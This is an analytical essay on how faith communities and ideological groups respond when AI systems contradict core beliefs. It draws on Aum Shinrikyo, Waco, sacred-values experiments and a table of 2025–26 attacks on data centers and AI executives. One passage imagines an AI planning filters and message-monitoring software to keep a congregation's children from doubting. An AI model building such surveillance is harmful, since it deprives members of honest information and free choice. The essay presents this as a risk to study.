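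Aum had begun killing before its election defeat. In 1988 a follower died during a harsh religious exercise, and the leaders hid the death. In early 1989 they killed a member who wanted to leave, and that November they murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. The defeat may have changed whom the group was willing to kill. Its earlier victims were people who could expose its crimes, but after the election it tried to poison the public, who had shown at the polls that few of them wanted Asahara's help.

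Persecution only partly explains Aum's violence. Parents, reporters and villagers did oppose the group, and the Matsumoto attack targeted judges hearing a land dispute. But many of the complaints concerned real abuses, and the police left Aum alone for years. Aum seems to have attacked the subway when it did because it feared a police raid. The group faced no material crisis, since it was rich and its scientists could have found good jobs elsewhere.

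Leadership is the strongest explanation for the violence. Ian Reader's *Religious Violence in Contemporary Japan* (2000) traces it mainly to the movement's internal development. Asahara taught that killing could benefit the victim's soul, and senior disciples competed to prove their devotion. Carl Shulman fears officials might compete in a similar way under a regime that measured loyalty. Most ordinary members knew nothing about the murders. Successor groups kept many of the teachings after Asahara's arrest but have not repeated the attacks, though police have also watched them closely.

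### Sacred values and offers of money

A sacred value is one that people refuse to trade for money or comfort. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), the psychologist Jeremy Ginges, the anthropologist Scott Atran and colleagues tested how people react when offered such a trade. They described possible peace deals to 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Each deal required the participants' own side to give up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return.

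Some participants read only that deal. Others read a version that added a material benefit, such as foreign aid, or one in which the enemy also gave up something sacred to it. Among people who held the value sacred, the material benefit increased anger and support for violent opposition, while the enemy's sacrifice reduced both. The material benefit did not backfire among people who regarded the same issue as an ordinary interest.

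Morteza Dehghani, Atran, Ginges and colleagues reported a similar pattern in Iran in 2010. A small minority of Iranians treated nuclear energy as sacred, and they disapproved more of a deal to give it up when the deal included economic rewards. The researchers did not find this pattern for nuclear weapons. Many of the same researchers worked on both papers, though, and participants were reacting to hypothetical deals. Nobody seems to have repeated these experiments on the scale of the 39-laboratory test of cognitive dissonance.

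These experiments tested reactions to offers, so they help predict how believers would react to outsiders who want them to accept an AI system's answer about a holy book. They are little help in predicting reactions to the answer itself, which is a claim rather than an offer. If a foundation offered the Lamp Chapel $200,000 to print the printer's pamphlets alongside Ruth Amsel's book, members who had only been doubtful about the AI system might become furious with the foundation. An apology from the foundation for earlier mockery of the chapel might help more.

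### Identity fusion

The psychologist William Swann and colleagues use the term identity fusion for the feeling of being completely one with a group. They often measure it by showing people pairs of circles, one for the self and one for the group, and asking which pair best shows their relationship to the group. People who choose the pair in which the self circle is entirely inside the group circle count as fused.

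In a 2010 experiment, Swann, Ángel Gómez and colleagues asked Spaniards to imagine a runaway trolley about to kill five of their countrymen. About three-quarters of the fused participants said they would jump in front of it to save the five, compared with about a quarter of the others. The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and colleagues (2014) used the measure to survey 179 members of Libyan revolutionary battalions during the 2011 uprising. Nearly all were fused with both their families and their battalions. When they had to pick one, 45% of frontline fighters chose the battalion, compared with 28% of those who did support work.

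A 2023 meta-analysis by Varmann and colleagues found that fusion is correlated with willingness to make sacrifices for a group. However, it is easy to claim such willingness in a questionnaire, and the Libyan survey cannot show whether men went to the front because they were fused or became fused by fighting there. Whitehouse argues that shared suffering creates fusion. If so, members of a congregation who are publicly humiliated together might become more devoted to one another even if they are less sure of the doctrine. The True Word group came out of its shelters with its faith intact and harmed no one. Fusion may therefore make people readier to fight if something else persuades them that the group is under attack.

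### Conflict with outside authorities

Two studies of new religions argue that violence usually grows out of conflict between a group and its opponents. *How the Millennium Comes Violently* (Wessinger, 2000) calls a group "fragile" when internal failures and outside opposition together endanger its most important goal, and it turns to violence to preserve that goal. *Apocalypse Observed* (Hall et al., 2000) traces how former members, worried relatives, reporters and officials can form an alliance whose pressure seems to confirm a group's belief that the final battle has begun.

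Their main American example is the Branch Davidians, a group descended from Seventh-day Adventism. Federal agents raided the group's home near Waco, Texas, in February 1993, looking for illegal weapons, and four agents and six members died. The FBI then surrounded the building for 51 days. When agents moved in with tear gas, a fire broke out and 76 people died. Three years later the FBI faced the Montana Freemen, an armed antigovernment group. This time it consulted scholars, including Wessinger, and waited 81 days until the Freemen surrendered without a fight.

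Two standoffs are too few to prove that patience works, and the groups differed in many ways. Heaven's Gate is also hard to fit into the theory, because the group had little conflict with anyone when 39 of its members killed themselves in California in 1997. Its two founders had taught that followers would board a spacecraft in their living bodies, but one founder, Bonnie Nettles, died of cancer in 1985. The other, Marshall Applewhite, then taught that the body was only a container that a soul could leave behind. This reinterpretation preserved the belief after Nettles's death, but it later allowed members to see suicide as a way to leave for the spacecraft.

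### AI in end-times sermons

Some American Christians already include AI in their account of the last days. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article, describes a sermon on the Book of Revelation by Joseph Hutchinson, pastor of a Baptist church of about 150 people in Orangeburg, South Carolina. "AI wants to be God," Hutchinson warned. The congregation had been asking about AI, and Hutchinson said that no other subject in roughly 50 years of preaching, including war and the economy, had caused so much anxiety.

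Preachers have also linked earlier technologies, including bar codes and credit cards, to Revelation. AI fits more easily because Revelation 13 describes an image that speaks and demands worship. Hutchinson told the Journal that the more people predict doom from AI, the more others will conclude that "the Bible must be right". If an AI system then denied that Revelation foretells anything, a congregation that reads AI this way could take the denial as the deception it had been told to expect.

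None of this is a call for violence. Most Christians who expect these events believe that God will defeat the beast, and the same chapter of Revelation urges believers to be patient. The risk Higgins identifies for AI companies is political, because churches are good at organizing people.

The opinion essay *Data Centers, Demons, and the De-Churching of America* (Johnson, 2026) compares protests against data centers to Pentecostal revivals and describes the protesters as a mostly unchurched crowd that treats technology companies as a legion of demons. Johnson argues that people panic about AI because they have lost confidence in God's providence. The essay describes meetings but gives no data on who attended them, and Hutchinson's congregation is anxious about AI even though its members attend church.

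### Attacks on AI companies and data centers

In September 2025, RANE's *The Coming Violent Backlash Against AI* found only sporadic plots and a few low-level attacks on AI infrastructure. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) lists further attacks from late 2025 and early 2026 and the motives the attackers gave. *Beyond Misuse* gives more detail on the two American cases.

| Date | Attack | Stated or apparent motive |
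|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Arson at the building site of an AI data center in Meudon, France | The owner's alleged part in mass surveillance and the war in Gaza |
| January 2026 | Sabotage of power cables in Berlin, cutting off 45,000 homes | Disrupting fossil fuels and AI's power-hungry data centers to protect the earth |
| April 6, 2026 | 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center | A note reading "No Data Centers" |
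| April 7, 2026 | Incendiary devices at the site of a university technology center in Pisa, Italy | Links between technology, research and warfare |
| April 10, 2026 | Firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | Fear that AI will cause human extinction |

Anarchist groups claimed the attacks in France, Germany and Italy. The suspect in the attack on Altman's home, a 20-year-old Texan named Daniel Moreno-Gama, allegedly went on to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down and kill the people inside. He was reportedly carrying a list of AI executives and investors with their home addresses. According to Lubrano, he had allegedly written that someone who urges others to kill must "lead by example". *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty. *Police Search For Potential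 Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that in June police were still trying to find out whether he had help.

Ellis and colleagues describe several threats against employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. One man, who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name, accused the company of theft and allegedly threatened to skin employees' children as punishment. *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats* (Gliha and Freeman, 2026) reports that local officials have also received threats and that police have arrested residents at public meetings about data centers. In July, members of Extinction Rebellion threw balloons of acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, at a future Microsoft data center (Wilkins, 2026, *Climate Activists Pelt Microsoft Data Center With Balloons Full of Acid*). *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) describes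 a break-in where protestors left graffiti urging people to burn data centers.

Job losses come up more often in online discussions than among the motives of known attackers. The Soufan Center (2025), which studies security threats, found that people discussing data centers online often called for destroying them before they could wipe out people's livelihoods.

One violent group formed around beliefs about AI. *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree* (Cathell, 2026) describes the Zizians as an allegedly homicidal group that wanted to stop the rise of AI. Yet its members' alleged victims include a landlord and a Border Patrol agent, neither of whom had anything to do with building AI.

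HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* cautions that the April attacks do not prove a unified movement exists. Lubrano agrees that most attackers acted alone or in small, loosely connected cells, and adds that nobody keeps a comprehensive database of such attacks, so it is hard to tell how much of the apparent rise is real.

### Did an AI system's answer provoke any of them?

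No known attack on an AI company or data center in 2025 or 2026 happened because an AI system contradicted the attacker's religious, political or professional beliefs. The attackers objected to what they thought AI would do to the world, the climate or their neighborhood, and someone who fears that AI will cause human extinction sees each new advance as confirmation of that fear.

The nearest case is a threat in South Korea that was apparently a joke. In November 2026 a man in his 40s told Anthropic's chatbot Claude that he would blow up the company's headquarters. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that he had grown frustrated with Claude's responses. Anthropic passed the message to the FBI, which contacted the Korean police, who searched his home and found nothing dangerous. He told the police he had disliked an answer and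 lost his temper, according to Global Times' *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026). Neither report connects his anger to a deeper belief.

Such attacks might well stay rare, since chatbots seldom contradict a religion outright and users can easily stop using one that does. Hall and Wessinger would probably worry more about the police response. If a member of an isolated sect typed the same threat in anger, armed police might arrive at a group that already expected persecution.

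*Beyond Misuse* suggests how anger at an AI system could shift to a person. When a machine causes harm, it is often unclear who made the decision, so people may blame someone they can see, such as an executive or a councilman. The theory concerns harms such as lost jobs and refused benefits, and the paper presents it as a framework that still needs testing. But it fits the people on the Lamp Chapel farm, who could not threaten an AI system and threatened the archivist instead.

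Believers may also attack people in their own community. Some Xhosa harmed other Xhosa who kept their cattle, and one of Aum's first murder victims was a member who wanted to leave. If an AI system's answer ever leads to violence, the person in most danger may be the member who asked the question or the relative who accepted the answer. Researchers who count only attacks on data centers would miss those cases, and the police might record them as family disputes.

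## Forecasting which communities will respond in which way

Violence is so rare that a forecast that a community will turn violent over an AI system's answer will nearly always be wrong. It is harder to predict whether rejection, reinterpretation, accommodation or a gradual loss of members will follow. No researcher has yet followed a whole community while an AI system contradicted its foundational belief, so forecasts must rely on older cases and on experiments with individuals.

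### Conditions that favor each response

In the table below, "moderate" evidence means that several cases involving real communities support the same conclusion. "Weak" means a few cases that have other possible explanations, or experiments on individuals. "Very weak" means little beyond arithmetic. No condition has strong evidence.

| Condition | Response it favors | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Members can check the claim by a method they already accept | Accommodation; if they can't check it, rejection | Moderate: Go players and mathematicians, though mostly on peripheral beliefs |
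| An office has the authority to revise doctrine | Reinterpretation, with one official reading; without such an office, competing readings | Moderate: two large churches, over long periods |
| Leaving costs members their family, job or home | Outward conformity and private doubt; if leaving is cheap, disaffiliation | Weak: nobody has compared similar communities with different costs |
| Members already trust AI on the subject | Accommodation or disaffiliation; if they distrust it, rejection | Weak: a worked example and short trials |
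| Leaders control which AI systems members use | Longer rejection, with evasion by people who need AI for work | Weak: Haredi filters, and scientists in countries without ChatGPT |
| Independently built systems agree | Accommodation or reinterpretation | Very weak: arithmetic, and creationists have long resisted agreement among geologists |
| The challenge is sudden and public | A quick official explanation, or collapse in a small new group; if it is slow, losses among the young | Weak: a few failed prophecies, and religious decline that had other causes |
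| Outsiders threaten the community or offer it money to change | Rejection and, rarely, radicalization | Weak: a few standoffs and some hypothetical peace deals |

The first condition needs the most caution. Experts quickly gave up beliefs that were easy to check, but a community might still resist a checkable claim if it contradicts a belief that supports the community's schools and leaders. Trust may matter less than the worked example suggests, since participants in one set of trials moved toward the views of chatbots they considered biased.

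The conditions can also work against each other. A claim may be easy to check in principle, but leaders may keep members away from any AI system that would show them how. Such control probably matters most in the first few years. Most Haredim, for example, now use the internet despite their leaders' early attempts to keep them offline.

### Four forecasts

These forecasts concern each community's official position, since individual members will respond in different ways.

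| Community | Most likely response | Confidence | What would refute the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A young-earth creationist congregation | Rejection. In ten years it will still require its teachers to affirm a young earth. | 90% | It drops or loosens the requirement. |
| A centrally governed church facing a historical finding | Reinterpretation. Within ten years of outside scholars confirming the finding, it will publish a compatible reading without saying that it taught an error. | 55% | It is still denying or ignoring the finding after ten years, or it openly admits an error. |
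| A ruling party with an official ideology | Rejection. If it is still in power in ten years, it will still justify its rule by the ideology and restrict chatbots that dispute it. | 85% | It abandons that justification, or lets a public chatbot dispute the ideology freely for a year. |
| A secular movement whose central empirical claim fails | Reinterpretation. Within three years it will pursue the same goal for a different main reason. | 60% | It still leads with the failed claim, openly retracts it, or closes. |

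If these percentages are right, about three of the four forecasts should come true. The chance that all four do is only about 25%, assuming the outcomes are independent (0.90 × 0.55 × 0.85 × 0.60), so one failure would be weak evidence against the percentages. A better test would be to choose 100 creationist congregations now and follow them all, including any that close. After ten years, about 10 of those still open should have changed their position. If 20 or more had, the 90% forecast was probably too high, unless a single denomination had made the change for all of them.

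The creationist forecast is the most certain because the congregation has already heard the answer an AI system would give about the age of the earth, and creationist publishers already supply replies to it. Teenagers in the congregation may still gradually leave, and some adults may quietly come to accept an older earth. The main reason for doubt is that a congregation without a central authority can adopt an old-earth reading of Genesis whenever its pastor and members want to.

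The centrally governed church's response is easier to forecast than its timing. The Latter-day Saint church took more than forty years after it received the papyri to publish its essay on the Book of Abraham. Members can now find old records much faster, which should put more pressure on leaders, but a ten-year deadline is still short. With a fifty-year deadline, a forecast of 80% would be reasonable. The forecast also depends on the finding, because a church can explain its founder's borrowing from other writers much more easily than a forgery.

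A ruling party can punish people who leave and decide which chatbots they may use. It can also change its policies while keeping its creed. In 1981 the Chinese Communist Party officially blamed Mao Zedong for grave errors in the Cultural Revolution but kept Mao Zedong Thought as a guiding ideology. In 2002 it opened membership to private business owners while still calling itself the vanguard of the working class. The forecast applies only if the party stays in power, because a collapse would be hard to predict. The economist Timur Kuran argued in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) that people who hide their real opinions from a repressive government also hide them from each other, so support can look solid until shortly before it disappears. If citizens privately tell an AI system their doubts, the system's owner might learn of them before other citizens do.

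The secular movement could be a campaign for a four-day week that has always promised employers no loss of output. Suppose AI systems reanalyze the trials and find that output clearly fell, and economists confirm it. The campaign would probably shift to arguing that people deserve more rest, just as opponents and supporters of same-sex marriage fell back on moral opinion when the facts contradicted their views. Some employers and donors would leave, since they would lose little by doing so.

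At least one organization has outlasted a failed forecast by one of its founders. Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* (1968) forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. They did not, but Zero Population Growth, which Ehrlich helped found in 1968, still exists as Population Connection and campaigns for access to family planning, among other things. This one case is weak evidence, because movements that closed after a similar failure are easier to forget.

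### Earlier forecasts about a superior intelligence

Long before chatbots existed, people were forecasting how believers would react to a superior alien intelligence. Brookings' *Communications, Technology, and Extraterrestrial Life* describes a report that the social psychologist Donald Michael and a team at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organization, wrote for NASA in 1960. About two pages covered the discovery of alien life, which the team thought would most likely come by radio. The report said the news might unite humanity, or it might become "simply one of the facts of life" because messages would take so long to travel. The team recommended more research, including on how leaders might share or withhold the news.

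The report's footnotes contained bolder forecasts. In one, the anthropologist Rhoda Metraux wrote that the discovery would be "electrifying" for fundamentalist and anti-science sects. The same note mentioned speculation that scientists and engineers might be the most devastated, because their professions are most closely associated with mastering nature. That looks perceptive after October 2026, when some mathematicians took AI's results as a loss. The speculation concerned an alien science that might invalidate human theories, though, whereas AI mostly added theorems to the ones mathematicians already had.

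The physicist Paul Davies, quoted by Catholic News Agency (2008), thought that aliens who had given up religion as superstition might quickly persuade humans to do the same. If the aliens still practiced something like a religion, he thought humans would soon want to convert to it.

Peters and Froehlig surveyed 1,325 people for *The Peters ETI Religious Crisis Survey* to test whether contact with extraterrestrial intelligence (ETI) would cause a crisis of belief. Science on Religion's *Who's afraid of ETI* (2008) reports that space scientists commonly thought it would. In each of the seven religious traditions surveyed, more than 80% of respondents thought the discovery would not cause a crisis in their own beliefs, according to Science and Religion Today (2008). An evangelical wrote that aliens, too, will bow to Jesus.

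Counterbalance's *Analysis of Responses to Questions 3-5* shows that respondents were most confident about their personal beliefs, slightly less confident about their own tradition, and much less confident about the world's religions in general. About 34% of religious respondents predicted a crisis for the world's religions, compared with 69% of the 205 non-religious respondents.

Peters argues that believers know their own beliefs best, so anyone who forecasts a collapse has to show why believers are wrong about themselves. That is fair, but people can know what they believe and still misjudge how they would react to something they have never experienced. The respondents may also have been unusually comfortable with the idea of aliens. In a later American survey, reported in the Bowling Green Daily News article *Highly religious Americans are less likely to believe intelligent life exists*,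 44% of weekly worshippers said intelligent life exists on other planets, compared with 75% of people who seldom or never attend services.

The survey is also a poor guide to reactions to AI because its questions were about whether aliens exist, which most respondents did not think their religion ruled out. Several Latter-day Saints said their church already taught that aliens exist. No question covered how they would respond if aliens told them that Joseph Smith had invented the Book of Mormon. A closer comparison would need a superior intelligence that denied a specific doctrine and offered evidence.

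Non-religious respondents were twice as likely as religious ones to expect contact with aliens to cause a crisis for religion. No aliens have made contact, so nobody knows which group was right. Secular forecasters who expect AI to make people leave their churches may be making the same assumption that other people's faith is fragile. In Patheos' *NASA and Priests Preparing for ETI Contact*, the theologian Andrew Davison forecasts instead that many people would turn to their religious traditions for guidance after a discovery of alien life. Some people unsettled by AI may do the same, even if AI systems contradict parts of those traditions.

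### Would better advice bring agreement?

Carl Shulman expects AI to lead most people to agree on empirical facts. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who wrote Forethought's essay on moral convergence, also expect future people to have much more accurate factual beliefs and make fewer obvious reasoning errors. They doubt that this will lead people to agree about values.

In one analogy, moral reflection is like a walk. Two people who start at the same spot and walk ten meters in any direction will still be close together, but after 100 miles they could be very far apart. People's moral views may be similar today partly because hardly anyone has reflected for long. Much of the agreement also concerns goods such as health and wealth, which are useful for almost any purpose. Once people have plenty of these, they will have to decide what they want them for.

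MacAskill and Moorhouse also distinguish between wanting to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be, and wanting particular things that one already considers best. A Catholic with the first motivation might ask an AI adviser whether to remain a Catholic, while one with the second would ask how to be a better Catholic. Most people who seek advice seem closer to the second, as politicians are when they choose advisers who share their outlook. Even someone willing to hear the case for changing their values might not understand it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE.

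Their main argument applies whether or not moral truths exist independently of what people think. If such truths exist, the correct view would probably strike most people as strange, and people might learn it without acting on it or avoid learning it. If they don't, people who start with different intuitions and reflect in different ways have no single view to converge on. Two people could both decide that only happiness matters and still disagree about which experiences count as the happiest.

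This argument sets a demanding standard, because MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether humanity will agree closely enough to reach a nearly ideal future. Neighbors can share a town with much less agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse put more hope in trade between people with different values. For example, someone who cares about litter might agree to recycle if a neighbor who cares about recycling stops littering. A church and a secular town council could bargain in the same way without settling whether God exists.

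### Communities that use AI to stay as they are

Lock-in occurs when people protect a belief or value so well that later evidence or argument can't change it. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about decisions that bind the whole of humanity. A smaller version might begin when a pastor asks an AI system what AI will do to the congregation. Suppose the system honestly answers that members will probably lose their faith unless they use AI to defend it. The pastor asks for a plan, and the system suggests filters, lessons that prepare children for doubts, and software that reads their messages. An AI tutor teaches calculus very well but never mentions evolution, and members can read thousands of good novels in which nobody leaves the church.

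Raising the share of children who keep the faith would greatly slow the community's decline. In the imaginary town where 80% of believers' children kept the faith, the share of believers roughly halved in 75 years. If the pastor's plan raised that rate to 98%, halving would take about 34 generations, or 850 years. With slightly larger families, the community would not shrink at all. If medicine let the elders live for centuries, generations would also replace one another more slowly.

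Most of the evidence against this scenario comes from people who had to earn a living, such as the Haredi professionals who removed their filters and the scientists who used ChatGPT in restricted countries. If AI makes everyone rich enough not to work, that pressure disappears, and children in closed communities lose much less by missing out on careers.

Nearly everyone might eventually talk to an honest AI system that cares about their welfare, and it could help them see what their community had hidden, unless the community's own AI screened the conversation. Parents would have good reason to want such screening if the outside world were full of systems built to manipulate their children. But the screening could also mistake a sincere change of mind for the result of manipulation. A daughter who concluded from her own reading that the earth is old would look much like one whom a chatbot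 had misled.

A community can be isolated without being locked in. Its members might keep outside ideas away for generations and still change their beliefs by arguing among themselves, and adults might be free to leave. Lock-in would require the community to stop members both from changing their beliefs this way and from leaving. A ruling party or an AI company could protect its values in the same way, so the danger isn't specific to religion. A locked-in belief might be true, but if it were false, nobody would be able to find out.

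Full lock-in of this kind seems unlikely within the next ten years, with perhaps a 5% chance that it happens in even one community of more than 10,000 people. Partial versions, in which most children in a community learn mainly from an AI tutor built around the community's creed, seem much more likely than not.

### A patchwork instead of agreement

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing ... quilt*, argue that AI developers should stop expecting agreement. They use "Axiom of Rational Convergence" for the idea that reasonable people with enough time and information would end up with the same beliefs and values. They think a theory of AI safety can do without this axiom, just as mathematicians can replace the rule about parallel lines and get a different but consistent geometry.

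They think societies hold together because courts, laws and habits of compromise let people live with disagreement. They would let communities shape the norms of the AI systems they use, within limits set by the wider society. They would also divide decisions about AI among users, developers, companies and regulators. A company could supply a general model with basic safety rules, and a church or union could adapt it. They fear that imposing a single standard would cause resistance and erode trust.

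Leibo and colleagues go further than many pluralists by not assuming that communities will agree even on facts. They argue that communities differ over what counts as good evidence, with some relying on experiment and others on sacred texts or the wisdom of elders. This describes young-earth creationists and geologists well. But people with very different values did agree about the 3-3 invasion in Go, and anyone can compare the Lamp Chapel's book with the printer's pamphlets. Leibo and colleagues also allow that better information can settle some disagreements, which restores part of the distinction they set out to drop.

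They deny that their approach is relativism, because researchers can rigorously study which institutions prevent conflict. That defense works only if people from different communities can agree about the results. False beliefs can also harm outsiders. If a community's AI misinforms it about how a disease spreads, neighboring communities can catch the disease. The wider social limits would have to cover such cases, and somebody would have to decide which factual errors are serious enough to count.

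The proposal is more persuasive for questions that no shared test can settle. An AI system that assumes a particular view of God when it helps a Hindu family plan a funeral is rude and presumptuous. It can adapt to the family's customs without asserting that their beliefs are true.

### What should developers have AI say?

Developers could train AI systems to volunteer unwelcome conclusions, to give them only when asked, or to give them along with a way to check them. These policies overlap, and a developer could use different ones for different subjects.

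An AI system that volunteered its conclusions would reach people who don't know what to ask. A member of the Lamp Chapel who asks about its marriage rules might want to know about the pamphlets. But a system that brought them up whenever anyone mentioned the chapel would soon lose its users to a more agreeable system, because people in the experiments preferred chatbots that shared their views. Its mistakes would also spread further than a preacher's. If a popular system misdated a pamphlet, it could repeat the error to every member of a religion rather than to one congregation.

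An AI system that waits to be asked respects people's choice of subject, much as a tactful librarian does, but a person may act on a false belief without ever asking about it. The case for speaking up is strongest when a factual error could cause serious harm, as when someone believes that prayer makes insulin unnecessary. It is also fairly strong when someone is about to make a large sacrifice because of a claim that the evidence contradicts. For example, if a member wants help signing a house over to the chapel because they believe an angel dictated its book, the system should mention, at least briefly, that scholars dispute the book's origin.

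A way to check the answer would help whether or not the person had asked for it. Go players learned more from AI once they could see how it evaluated each move, and conspiracy believers changed their minds mainly in response to facts. But more evidence is not always better, since the political chatbots that presented the most facts also tended to make more false claims. Leibo and colleagues add that outsiders are prudent to resist long chains of abstract argument, which can hide errors and wishful thinking.

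A useful check is short and directs the reader to evidence outside the AI system. In a good answer to a member's question about the book, the system would say that about a third of it closely matches the pamphlets, name the archive that holds them, and show two matching passages side by side. It would also say that the conclusion depends on the dates printed on the pamphlets, which could be wrong. A skeptical elder would then know what to investigate, and might find that the conclusion is wrong.

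The best general policy for factual claims is to answer plainly when asked, show how to check the answer, and volunteer a conclusion only when much depends on it. This works less well for questions about God or whether an act is wrong, where an AI system can offer arguments and point out inconsistencies but can't refer people to records that would confirm the answer. On those questions, it should say which parts evidence could settle and present the rest as disputed.

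This policy should allow community-built AI some latitude. A Catholic chatbot can answer from a Catholic perspective, provided users know who tuned it and it does not deny that other scholars disagree. A user can reasonably ask an AI system not to mention the pamphlets, but the system should not lie if that user later asks directly whether the book copies anything.

Developers and communities could also agree on tests before anyone knows which side the answers will favor. A church might choose twenty manuscripts of known origin, check how well an AI system dates them, and decide in advance how much weight to give its conclusion about a disputed one. If they waited until after an unwelcome conclusion, leaders would have a strong incentive to find fault with the test.

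Researchers could recruit volunteers from real congregations to compare the policies. They should measure how many true and false conclusions members reach, rather than how many people give up a belief, because the AI system will sometimes be wrong. Suppose it answers 100 historical questions and gets 90 right. Members who accept 80% of both the right and the wrong answers would reach 72 true conclusions and 8 false ones. If a way to check the answers led them to accept 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones, they would reach 81 true conclusions and 2 false ones.
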